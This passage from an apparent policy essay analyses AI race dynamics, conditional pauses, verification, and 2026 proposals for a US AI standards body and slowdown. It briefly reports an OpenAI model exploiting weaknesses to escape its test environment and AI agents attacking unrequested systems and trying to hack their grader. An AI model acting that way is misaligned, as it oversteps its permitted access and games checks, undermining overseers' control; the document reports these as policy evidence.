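Competing developers limit one another to some extent. Customers can leave, governments can compare what the companies tell them, and an engineer who objects to a decision can resign and work for a rival. A single project would remove most of these checks and give whoever controlled it a decisive lead. Brundage accepts that a badly designed project could make the concentration of power much worse.

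He replies that a society can build a technology in one place and still share control over it. Electricity companies tend towards monopoly, so governments require them to serve everyone. In his project, governments and the public would help decide how the AI should behave and how much risk is acceptable. The most important decisions would need the consent of more parties, and people chosen at random might make some of them. Moving the AI's weights would require a visible series of decisions involving many people.

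The electricity comparison is weaker than it looks because a power company cannot overpower its regulator, while a project with by far the most capable AI in the world might be able to. The state hosting the project's data centres might also be able to. CERN's members respect its votes partly because no government would gain much by seizing a collider. Voting rules would also let a member with a secret programme vote for delay while it caught up, a problem Brundage anticipates.

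Another reply is that if a race ends with one company far ahead, that company will have the same power as the joint project, with no council of member states above it. This is persuasive to anyone who expects the race to produce a decisive lead. But if several developers stay roughly level, as they have so far, a merger would concentrate power that competition would otherwise spread among them. The objection therefore depends more on a forecast about AI progress than on the design of institutions.

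The Baruch Plan is a closer precedent than CERN. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control the dangerous parts of nuclear energy, and the Soviet Union refused. Brundage concedes that his project might fail in the same way, but he points to two differences. Companies developed AI before armies did, and only one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, makes a machine needed for the most advanced chips, so outsiders would find it hard to build a rival project in secret. The second difference may not last, because China is working to replace the parts of the supply chain that it cannot buy.

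### When a conditional pause pays

Developers give up less in a pause than in a merger, since they keep their companies, models and staff. Whether a self-interested developer should accept a pause depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to pause without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough spacing matter.

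| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each does best if both stop and worst if it stops while the other carries on. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B stopping.

- If A stops, it gets 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of 4*p*.
- If A continues, it gets 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

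Stopping is at least as good as continuing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* ≥ 2/3. A developer that prefers a joint pause to every other outcome should still continue if it thinks its rival is only 60% likely to stop. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate but fears being the only one to do so.

If the payoff for continuing while the other stops rises from 3 to 5, continuing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*. Stopping is then at least as good only if 4*p* ≥ 2 + 3*p*, or *p* ≥ 2, which is impossible for a probability. Trust doesn't help here, because even a developer certain that its rival will stop gets 5 by continuing and only 4 by stopping. This is the prisoners' dilemma, the name Hassabis himself uses for the situation.

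The choice between 3 and 5 is a judgment about what winning alone is worth. A developer that expects the first AGI to bring lasting dominance, and believes it can build one quickly and safely, will choose something like 5. One that thinks a hurried AGI would probably escape its control will choose 3 or less, because it would suffer the disaster too. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the higher figure. They grant that the case for racing has the form of a prisoners' dilemma, but argue that its supporters overestimate the rewards and underestimate how far racing provokes opponents to race. If they are right, a developer might want to stop out of self-interest, and its main problem would be getting assurance that the others would stop too.

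More rivals make assurance harder, and by Hassabis's count DeepMind has at least five. With the original payoffs, suppose that A faces five rivals, all of whom must stop for the pause to work. If each stops independently with probability *q*, all five stop with probability *q*⁵. A needs *q*⁵ ≥ 2/3, so *q* must be at least about 0.92. If each rival is only 90% likely to stop, the chance that all five stop is 59%, which is too low.

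The calculation assumes that the five companies decide separately. If one law bound them all, they would stop or continue together, and the required probability would fall back towards two thirds. A government can therefore make a pause attractive without making any single company more trustworthy. This supports the critics of Trazzi's hunger strike who wanted the laboratories to ask the US government for a rule.

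### What inspection adds

In the assurance game, no developer gains by continuing when the others have stopped, so each only needs to see that the others are stopping. If A can watch B's data centres and resume at once when B does, A no longer risks the payoff of 0. It gets 4 if B stops and about 2 if B does not, so A can safely offer to stop if B does.

The prisoners' dilemma also needs a penalty. Suppose that inspectors discover a secret programme with probability *d*, early enough for the other developer to resume, so that a developer caught cheating gets 2 instead of 5. A cheat then gets 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 5 − 3*d* on average, compared with 4 for keeping the agreement. Cheating has no advantage once *d* reaches one third, so inspectors could miss most secret programmes and still deter cheating, provided that the threat to resume is believable. The threat is believable here because the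 other developer would get 2 by resuming and 0 by continuing to wait.

Inspectors would mainly look for chips. Ho and colleagues note that advanced AI depends on a lot of computing power, which makes big training runs easier to find than most secret research. States may still refuse inspections that could expose their secrets to an adversary, although automated monitoring might check a training run without revealing what it contains. In earlier treaties, governments agreed on inspections for chemical weapons after difficult negotiations, but failed to do so for biological weapons.

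### What models of the race add

In the payoff example, developers can only stop or continue, but real developers also choose how careful to be. The first well-known model of that choice appeared in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

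A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. It also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that is more than 1.

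With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the risk is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, they choose full safety and the risk disappears. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend merging teams and building trust between them, and both recommendations support a joint project. They found that extra teams make a disaster less likely in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. The winner is then more likely to be a team strong enough to be careful and still win.

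The most surprising result is that the risk in the two-team example rises from 50% to about 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take less care over safety, so by this reasoning laboratories should keep their progress secret.

Recent models confirm the result about numbers and qualify the one about information. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that choose how much computing power to use to make their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Each laboratory therefore gets the whole benefit of going faster, which is a better chance of winning the market, but bears only a third of the danger that its speed adds. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if all three race at full speed, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project,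 a forecasting group. The levels below follow from that assumption and are not forecasts.

| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 81% |
| Three racing, but one slows to the common rule's pace by itself | 57% |
| One rule for all three, with a delay of at most a year | 47% |
| One rule for all three, with no limit on the delay | 6% |

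The fourth row bears on Hassabis's remark at Davos that a lone pause would be "no use". When one laboratory almost stops its capability research, the other two slow down too, but by less. The risk falls about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule. If that is even roughly right, restraint by one company is a poor substitute for an agreement but far from useless. The benefit depends on the size of the commercial prize, and with a smaller prize the rivals might speed up instead.

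Gan also finds that openness can slow a race. If every laboratory published its capability research at once, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace a common rule would set. This is the closest any of these models comes to CERN's open publication, and it would not require the laboratories to merge. But published methods would also reach foreign rivals, and Gan leaves those rivals out of the calculation.

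*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other do so. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can at top speed. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster becomes possible, and it would end both firms' profits. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is.

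- If the danger is low, the firms race.
- If it is moderate, they may either race or keep to the pace of safety research, and both patterns sustain themselves.
- If it is high, an all-out race no longer sustains itself, and keeping pace with safety does.

The middle case resembles the assurance game. Both firms would prefer to slow down together, but neither gains by slowing against a rival that always races. In one worked example, a leader that slows against such a rival ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, and even a loss that small is enough to keep the race going.

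In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, secrecy weakens the agreement. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can race unseen and build a lead before its rival reacts. This becomes more tempting as the gap between building a model and releasing it grows, and with moderate danger the agreement survives only if that gap is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues reach a conflicting result because their teams choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to each other, so news of a close rival only adds pressure. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's cheating by racing, so the agreement depends on their learning about it. A pause is closer to this second situation, because the parties would watch each other for months or years.

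Fudenberg and Koh also make it harder to infer a company's intentions from its speed. In their cooperative pattern, the firm that is behind races at full speed until it catches up, after which the two proceed together. A trailing laboratory that hurries may therefore be willing to slow down once it is level. Google's efforts to catch OpenAI and Anthropic would fit that pattern as well as they fit a plan to win outright.

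In the model, a follower's haste is harmless because only the most advanced system poses a danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The game was simplified, and its players did not face the legal and shareholder pressures that laboratory directors do, but the result suggests that a company may be least careful while it is catching up.

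### How long a verified pause could last

These models mostly leave out how an agreement would change as it aged. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. The follower would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader's new work, which would have ended. Inspectors would therefore have to discover a secret programme, and the leader would have to respond, within twelve months.

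The time a secret programme would need to catch up shrinks during a pause even if both sides comply, because they stop improving their models but keep buying chips. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts after one year of pause needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would work at the start of the pause but fail a year later, even though the visible gap between the two countries had not changed.

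More intensive inspection can make up for the lost time, but it costs more, and eventually the cost exceeds what the countries gain from the pause. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, this happens after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. These durations depend on invented values, but the time to respond would shrink under any values as long as computing power keeps growing. Slower growth in computing power would make an agreement last longer, so a pause that covered chips as well as training would be more stable.

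Closely matched rivals have even less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This weakens the hope that a close race between companies will make agreement easier. Being evenly matched removes one side's reason to refuse, but it also means that either side could take the lead by cheating for a short time.

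Even an agreement that persuades a calculating government to comply can offer little protection against one that miscalculates. At the start of Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a violation in time is enough to deter cheating, close to the one third in the simpler calculation above. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for.

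These results favour short pauses. The pause Hassabis suggested in 2022 might be short enough. For the ten extra years he imagined at Stanford, governments would need much cheaper inspections than Gan assumes, limits on chips, or a project that included every developer able to break away.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before release, for instance by letting in an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. Companies could take this step without a treaty. They would then learn sooner if a rival had begun to race, and would find it easier to believe a promise to slow down.

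## The 2026 proposals for a US standards body and a coordinated slowdown

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an institution that would do some of this outside checking. The month before, the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, only with partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the crackdown was "a bit of a wake-up call". By then he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories on his plan.

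Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July as a personal essay. It describes a commercial and geopolitical race in which AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He is confident that people can deal with the technical risks, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space". He proposes a US standards body to test AI, modelled on FINRA, which polices American brokerage firms. The industry would mostly pay for it, and the federal government would oversee it.

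### How the standards body would work

The body would first decide which models to cover by choosing benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and setting thresholds that rise as AI improves. Any developer with a model above the thresholds would become a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country and whether or not it publishes the model's weights. Hassabis would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Benchmarks can identify a powerful model that took little computing power to train, but nobody can apply them until the model exists. A developer might also try to keep its scores just below the thresholds. Hassabis expects developers to aim above them, because he thinks they will want the prestige of the title.

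Frontier Labs would at first share new models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Hassabis's wording makes 30 days the maximum, so a lab that shared a model one week before release would comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) instead reports the period as at least 30 days.

The examiners would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If it can act as an agent, they would also look for deception and attempts to get around its safeguards. They would check that people can read the model's reasoning. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with anything related to national security. The companies would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass without making it safer. Hassabis suggests revising the tests about every three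 months.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis writes that this requirement "could quickly follow", but he sets no date and does not say who would judge the tests good enough. The companies would also work with the body to fix serious faults found after release. Other good practices, such as vetting key staff and funding enough safety research, would remain recommendations.

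The body would need a large budget because it would compete with the companies for researchers and use many chips for its tests. In the essay, the board includes independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis went further in the Axios interview, describing a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

Nearly all these checks come just before release, but some of the danger comes earlier. The week after the essay appeared, Kahn reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of its restricted test environment during internal testing. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post some results, one of which required internet access that it did not have. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the environment until it could post them. OpenAI paused its use of the model and built new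 safeguards. A review in the last month before release would have come too late to prevent this. It would also come late for self-improvement, which Hassabis himself worries about. If a laboratory finished a model in March and submitted it in June, it could use the model to help build the next one for three months before examiners saw it.

### The slowdown clause

Hassabis writes in the essay that if the situation became serious enough, the body could go well beyond testing, including "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". Six months earlier, at Davos, he had said that a pause by the West alone would be no use. His proposal would let an American institution organise a slowdown among whichever developers it covers.

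Hassabis does not say whether the board, the government or the companies would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or what evidence they would need. "Coordinating" a slowdown is also weaker than ordering one. The plan's only penalty is exclusion from the American market, which does not hurt a company that keeps its best model for its own research. The body would need to see a laboratory's training runs and chip use to know whether it had slowed down, but Hassabis gives the body access only to models that are nearly ready for release.

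A coordinating body would still help in an assurance game, where each developer is willing to stop but does not want to be the only one. The body could name a date and tell every company that the others had agreed. In a prisoners' dilemma, it would also need inspectors and a penalty. The clause therefore provides an institution for carrying out an earlier conditional offer, but does not yet give anyone the means to enforce it.

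Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) noted that Hassabis's essay came after "Plan A", a blueprint by influential AI researchers for an internationally coordinated delay in building superintelligence. The delay is Plan A's main policy, but Hassabis treats it as a fallback.

### Shared tests in place of a shared laboratory

Under Hassabis's proposal for a CERN for AGI, scientists from many countries would take the last steps toward AGI together. Under the July plan, each company would keep building its own AGI and share its models only with an examiner. Hassabis does not mention CERN in the essay, but near the end he still wants to bring "the best minds together" and use the most rigorous scientific methods, much as he said at Davos.

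The plan is arguably a first step towards the older aim of a joint project. The body would employ leading researchers, own a lot of computing power and learn the weaknesses of every frontier model, all of which a joint project would need. Brundage's plan for such a project also puts shared testing before joint development. Hassabis hopes the American framework will be "a strong starting point" for international standards.

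But nothing in the essay suggests that testing models together would lead to building them together. FINRA has never tried to merge the brokerage firms it supervises, and companies would have to remain separate to compete for the title. There would also be little time for such a shift, because Hassabis expected AGI in a few years and the body would need some of that time to develop its tests and make them compulsory. Two months earlier, at Stanford, he had treated the joint facility as a missed chance. The standards body therefore looks like a replacement for that facility in the years before AGI. It does keep his 2022 idea of slowing down when AGI is close.

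He may still prefer a joint project but have chosen a plan that Washington could accept. Kahn calls the idea "politically astute", since the Trump administration would not have to pay for this body and had said repeatedly that it did not want to license AI models.

### Amodei's agency and Altman's forum

Hassabis's two main rivals published plans within about five weeks of his. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies planes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in the *Financial Times* for a US-led international forum modelled on the IAEA, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

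| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | FINRA | FAA | IAEA |
| What it covers | Models above benchmark thresholds | Models above a threshold of computing power | Countries and companies, as well as safety standards |
| How it starts | Voluntary review, compulsory later | Compulsory tests from the first day | Certification |
| Means of pressure | Access to the US market, once a pass is compulsory | The government blocks or reverses a release | Access to frontier models and markets |

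Hassabis and Amodei are closer on who should do the testing than the comparison with the FAA suggests. Amodei would accept private testers if the government authorised and inspected them. The two men disagree about who should have the power to reject a model. Hassabis would give it to a body that the companies fund. Amodei would give it to the government, but only for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and AI research automated enough to speed up the other three. He also asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He had reason to fear officials with too much discretion, since they had just frozen his own company's models.

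Under his compute threshold, a regulator can estimate a training run's computing power before it begins, but could miss a smaller model that performs just as well. Hassabis's benchmarks could identify that smaller model, but only once there is a model to test.

None of the three proposals would merge the companies, and they also differ in how they treat other countries. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members, denies them to adversaries, and gradually becomes so attractive that the whole world might join. He writes about outcompeting the regimes that stay outside. Hassabis never mentions China in his essay and would apply the same tests to everyone. Altman's forum would be international from the start, so it is the closest of the three to the IAEA-style auditor that Hassabis suggested in 2023.

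Rivals welcomed Hassabis's plan. Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". Suleyman and his superior at Microsoft, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Kahn reports that even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, thought it better than direct government regulation. This agreement made the plan easier to carry out, but it may also mean that the companies did not expect the plan to burden them much.

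### Objections and replies

Critics who expect the companies to capture the standards body can point to the complaints about FINRA that Kahn collects. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to obey the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

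An AI body might be even more exposed. FINRA has thousands of member firms and can expel one without endangering its budget, while the AI body would depend on perhaps half a dozen companies. Those companies could also gain from strict rules because, as Axios points out, they already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification, and smaller competitors do not.

Hassabis's design addresses part of this. Independent members could outvote the companies, secret tests would be harder to game, and a start-up would face no review until its model reached the frontier. A majority on the board would not stop a company from threatening to withhold its money, but fees fixed by law would. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, similarly argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies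 can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the AI safety organisation LawZero, objected to the voluntary start. He told reporters he understood the practical argument for it but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Amodei disagrees with Hassabis about starting gradually, but he provides the best argument for it. He writes that when Anthropic set itself fixed safety requirements, minor ones could take up 95% of the work while the list missed some of the biggest risks. A company can correct such a list much faster than Congress can. This supports a trial period only if it has an end date.

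Chinese developers' only clear reason to submit their models is access to American customers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions whether that is enough. Kahn offers a partial answer from medicine, where many countries rely in practice on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions. If the AI tests earned a similar reputation, a developer might want to pass them to sell in any country. That incentive would not apply to a model that a government built for its own army, because nobody would need to sell it.

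Models with public weights are even harder to regulate. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 that same July, and it nearly equalled the best American models. Once a developer publishes the weights, people can download them whether or not the model has passed a test. A US rule could stop American cloud companies from hosting the model, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. Hassabis told Axios that dangerous capabilities could be in open-source models, beyond any government's control, within 18 months. He includes open models in his framework but does not explain how it would control them.

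In June, China called for a different kind of institution, a global AI organisation open to all countries. In July, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that no single country should dominate AI. He offered Chinese technology and training to developing nations, and his government was promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization. Many governments may prefer an organisation they can join to a US standards body whose tests they would have to accept without a say in them.

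Hassabis's implicit reply is that one government can act faster than a hundred, and he wanted the standards body to start within months. An American body could also develop tests that other countries later adopt, as he hopes. But in 2025 he insisted that any effective arrangement "has to be international", and China has little reason to let an American board tell its companies when to slow down. A slowdown that included Chinese laboratories would need China's agreement, even if the tests might spread without it.

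### September 2026

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that, in addition to testing, companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

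Amodei proposed three steps.

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can examine training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

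The evaluators would fill the gap in Hassabis's plan by seeing a model months before its release. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Amodei did not want to halt training, but he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, now that researchers had models capable enough to be worth studying.

Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). Hassabis replied on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", as Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported. Legg was slightly less enthusiastic. According to Constantin, he told the *Financial Times* that capabilities must not outrun safety controls, and called Amodei's idea "interesting directionally" and "worth considering".

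Neither man promised that DeepMind would slow down, and neither had the authority to, since Kavukcuoglu now ran the laboratory. Their replies are evidence of what two of DeepMind's founders thought desirable.

Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objected to letting the industry set its own pace and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit on everyone's speed would tend to preserve the current ranking, which suits a leader better than a company catching up. Google could therefore lose more than Anthropic by agreeing to one, so Hassabis's support for the idea is slightly stronger evidence of sincerity than Amodei's. It would be much stronger evidence if Google had accepted a limit. Even Anthropic set a mixed example, since by November it was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to a group's findings reported in ABC News' *Anthropic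 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

Four days after Amodei's essay, Hassabis, Legg and Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute. Its first essays covered economic policy for AGI, how far people can follow a model's reasoning, global access and human flourishing. The directors wrote that researchers from Google, DeepMind and elsewhere "will not always agree". The institute can publish arguments for a slowdown but has no power to arrange one. It states that its essays are not Google's official view, so their recommendations do not commit the company.

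In interviews about the launch, two of the directors sounded more international than the July plan. Manyika did not see how anyone could handle safety "on a country-by-country basis" when people everywhere would use the technology (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*), though his remark did not commit Google to an international agreement. Legg described science as the work of a global community, whether a breakthrough happened in China, Japan or the United States.

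### What Google signed

On 29 September, Pichai committed Google to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company also signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026) describes the commitments as internal controls, independent audits and board-level scrutiny.

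The companies also promised to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems behave as intended, and to try to ensure that their AI does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) makes clear that it is legally voluntary, though the accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

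Google thus accepted outside scrutiny in principle, but not a slower pace. Basu summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei, who had signed for Anthropic, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

### The antitrust problem

Companies that agree to slow down together may break American antitrust law. The law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they supply, because customers usually end up with less choice or higher prices. A company may decide on its own to delay a model, but if three companies promise each other to delay, their customers can argue that they have formed a cartel, whatever their motive.

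Public statements in favour of a slowdown do not by themselves prove such an agreement. But a conditional pause requires a chief executive to answer a rival's proposal with "I will if you will", and giving that answer is a legal risk.

Much safety work carries less of this legal risk, because companies can usually share test methods or report security flaws without agreeing to supply less. An agreed limit on the pace of development is much closer to what the law forbids. It is probably the sort of coordination that Amodei called "legally challenging" and thought would need government support.

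Federal oversight could help here. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to commission rates that the exchange's members had fixed together, because the Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to supervise those rates. A slowdown that a federal agency supervised under a similar law might also be exempt, but one that the companies arranged through a private body probably would not be. The slowdown clause is therefore the part of Hassabis's design that depends most on government participation.

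### The body's progress by December

Hassabis wanted the standards body operating "before year-end", and for a while the administration seemed to be moving toward the same goal. Within a week of his essay, it was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models with the industry's help, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop the plan, under which the SEC would supervise the new body as it supervises FINRA. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such organisations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warned that design choices made that summer would decide whether the regulator worked.

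Chris Fall resigned in July as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, after about three months in the job. The center would have been a natural partner for the proposed standards body.

On 15 September OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal. Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the three companies had first wanted federal oversight but now intended to set up the authority themselves. Without a federal supervisor, the authority would lose one of Hassabis's answers to the charge of industry capture, along with the legal protection that a coordinated slowdown may need. Trump said the next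 day that he was considering a separate ten-person board to police AI safety.

It is unclear whether the authority had begun work by early December. Compulsory testing was further away. In November, Amodei (2026) was still offering "an early outline" of possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with compulsory audits, evaluators inside the companies and speed limits on self-improvement. He also noted that the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a smaller step that Hassabis's essay had not included. The hotline let the two governments warn each other without first agreeing on who should write the rules.

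## Insider accounts of DeepMind's attempts to gain independence from Google

Hassabis's July plan would let outside examiners test Google's models shortly before release. Years earlier, he and his co-founders had asked Google for a much larger concession, that people from outside the company share control of AGI if DeepMind built it. They negotiated over this in private until 2021. The founders could not impress regulators or recruits with secret talks, so the episode is better evidence of what they wanted than most of their interviews.

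Most of what outsiders know about DeepMind's attempts to gain independence from Google comes from three journalists. In 2019, Hal Hodson described DeepMind's contract with Google in *1843*, the *Economist*'s sister magazine. In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that the talks about independence had ended. Sebastian Mallaby obtained internal documents for his biography of Hassabis. All three say the founders wanted to limit Google's control, but they differ on how much protection DeepMind already had.

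### The hope for a single laboratory

When DeepMind started in 2010, hardly anyone else was trying to build AGI, and Hassabis hoped that one group of scientists could build it without a race. Mallaby writes that Hassabis thought the best chance of safe AI was a "singleton", a single project that reaches superintelligence with no rival close behind. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in "a secluded research center", according to passages from the biography quoted in *Book review*, a LessWrong post.

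Mallaby compares this centre to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Hassabis seems to have liked the comparison. DeepMind's first office was near the London street crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. At a book launch transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby recalled Hassabis calling the location perfect "because we are the new Manhattan Project". Mallaby was retelling a conversation, so these may not be Hassabis's exact words.

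The secluded centre has some of the appeal of a CERN for AGI, since the best scientists would work together without competitors hurrying them. But CERN publishes its results and gives its member states votes, while Hassabis imagined a secret project that he would convene himself. He would also have needed a lead over rivals, because top scientists would join only if no rival offered them a better place to work. His early hope for a single project is therefore evidence that he wanted to avoid a race, but not that he wanted to share control with other countries or companies.

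In 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said more bluntly that Hassabis had meant to reach AGI first with Google's resources, then use the lead to make it safe, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*. That would be the mixed strategy, but Kokotajlo was describing a competitor's plan at second hand. He pointed to lawsuit emails in which OpenAI's founders worried that Hassabis might use AGI to become a dictator. The emails are much better evidence of the founders' fears than of Hassabis's plans.

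The hope lasted for years after rivals appeared. Mallaby said at the launch that DeepMind was "super chill" about competition in 2016 because it was far ahead, and that it did not really worry until ChatGPT. *The God Machine*, Hidden Forces' summary of another interview with him, also says that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 destroyed what remained of the hope. When Hassabis talked about a pause in March 2022 without mentioning rivals, he may still have thought that DeepMind's own decision would matter most.

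### The terms of the 2014 sale

Accounts differ on whether Hassabis needed to sell DeepMind. According to *Book review*, Peter Thiel, its main early investor, had by late 2012 refused to invest more, and Hassabis disliked how much time fundraising took. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, wrote that the company had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. In both accounts, Google's computing power was part of the attraction.

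Hassabis turned down two other buyers. Facebook offered more than Google did, but he doubted that Mark Zuckerberg understood how important AI was. Over dinner, Hassabis brought up augmented reality and 3D printing, and Zuckerberg was as enthusiastic about those as he was about AI. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, and Hassabis replied that Musk did not have enough computers.

Google promised not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. It also agreed to an independent safety board with the final say on the release of AI, Mallaby told Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. Hassabis did not want that decision left to a corporate board that had to pursue profit.

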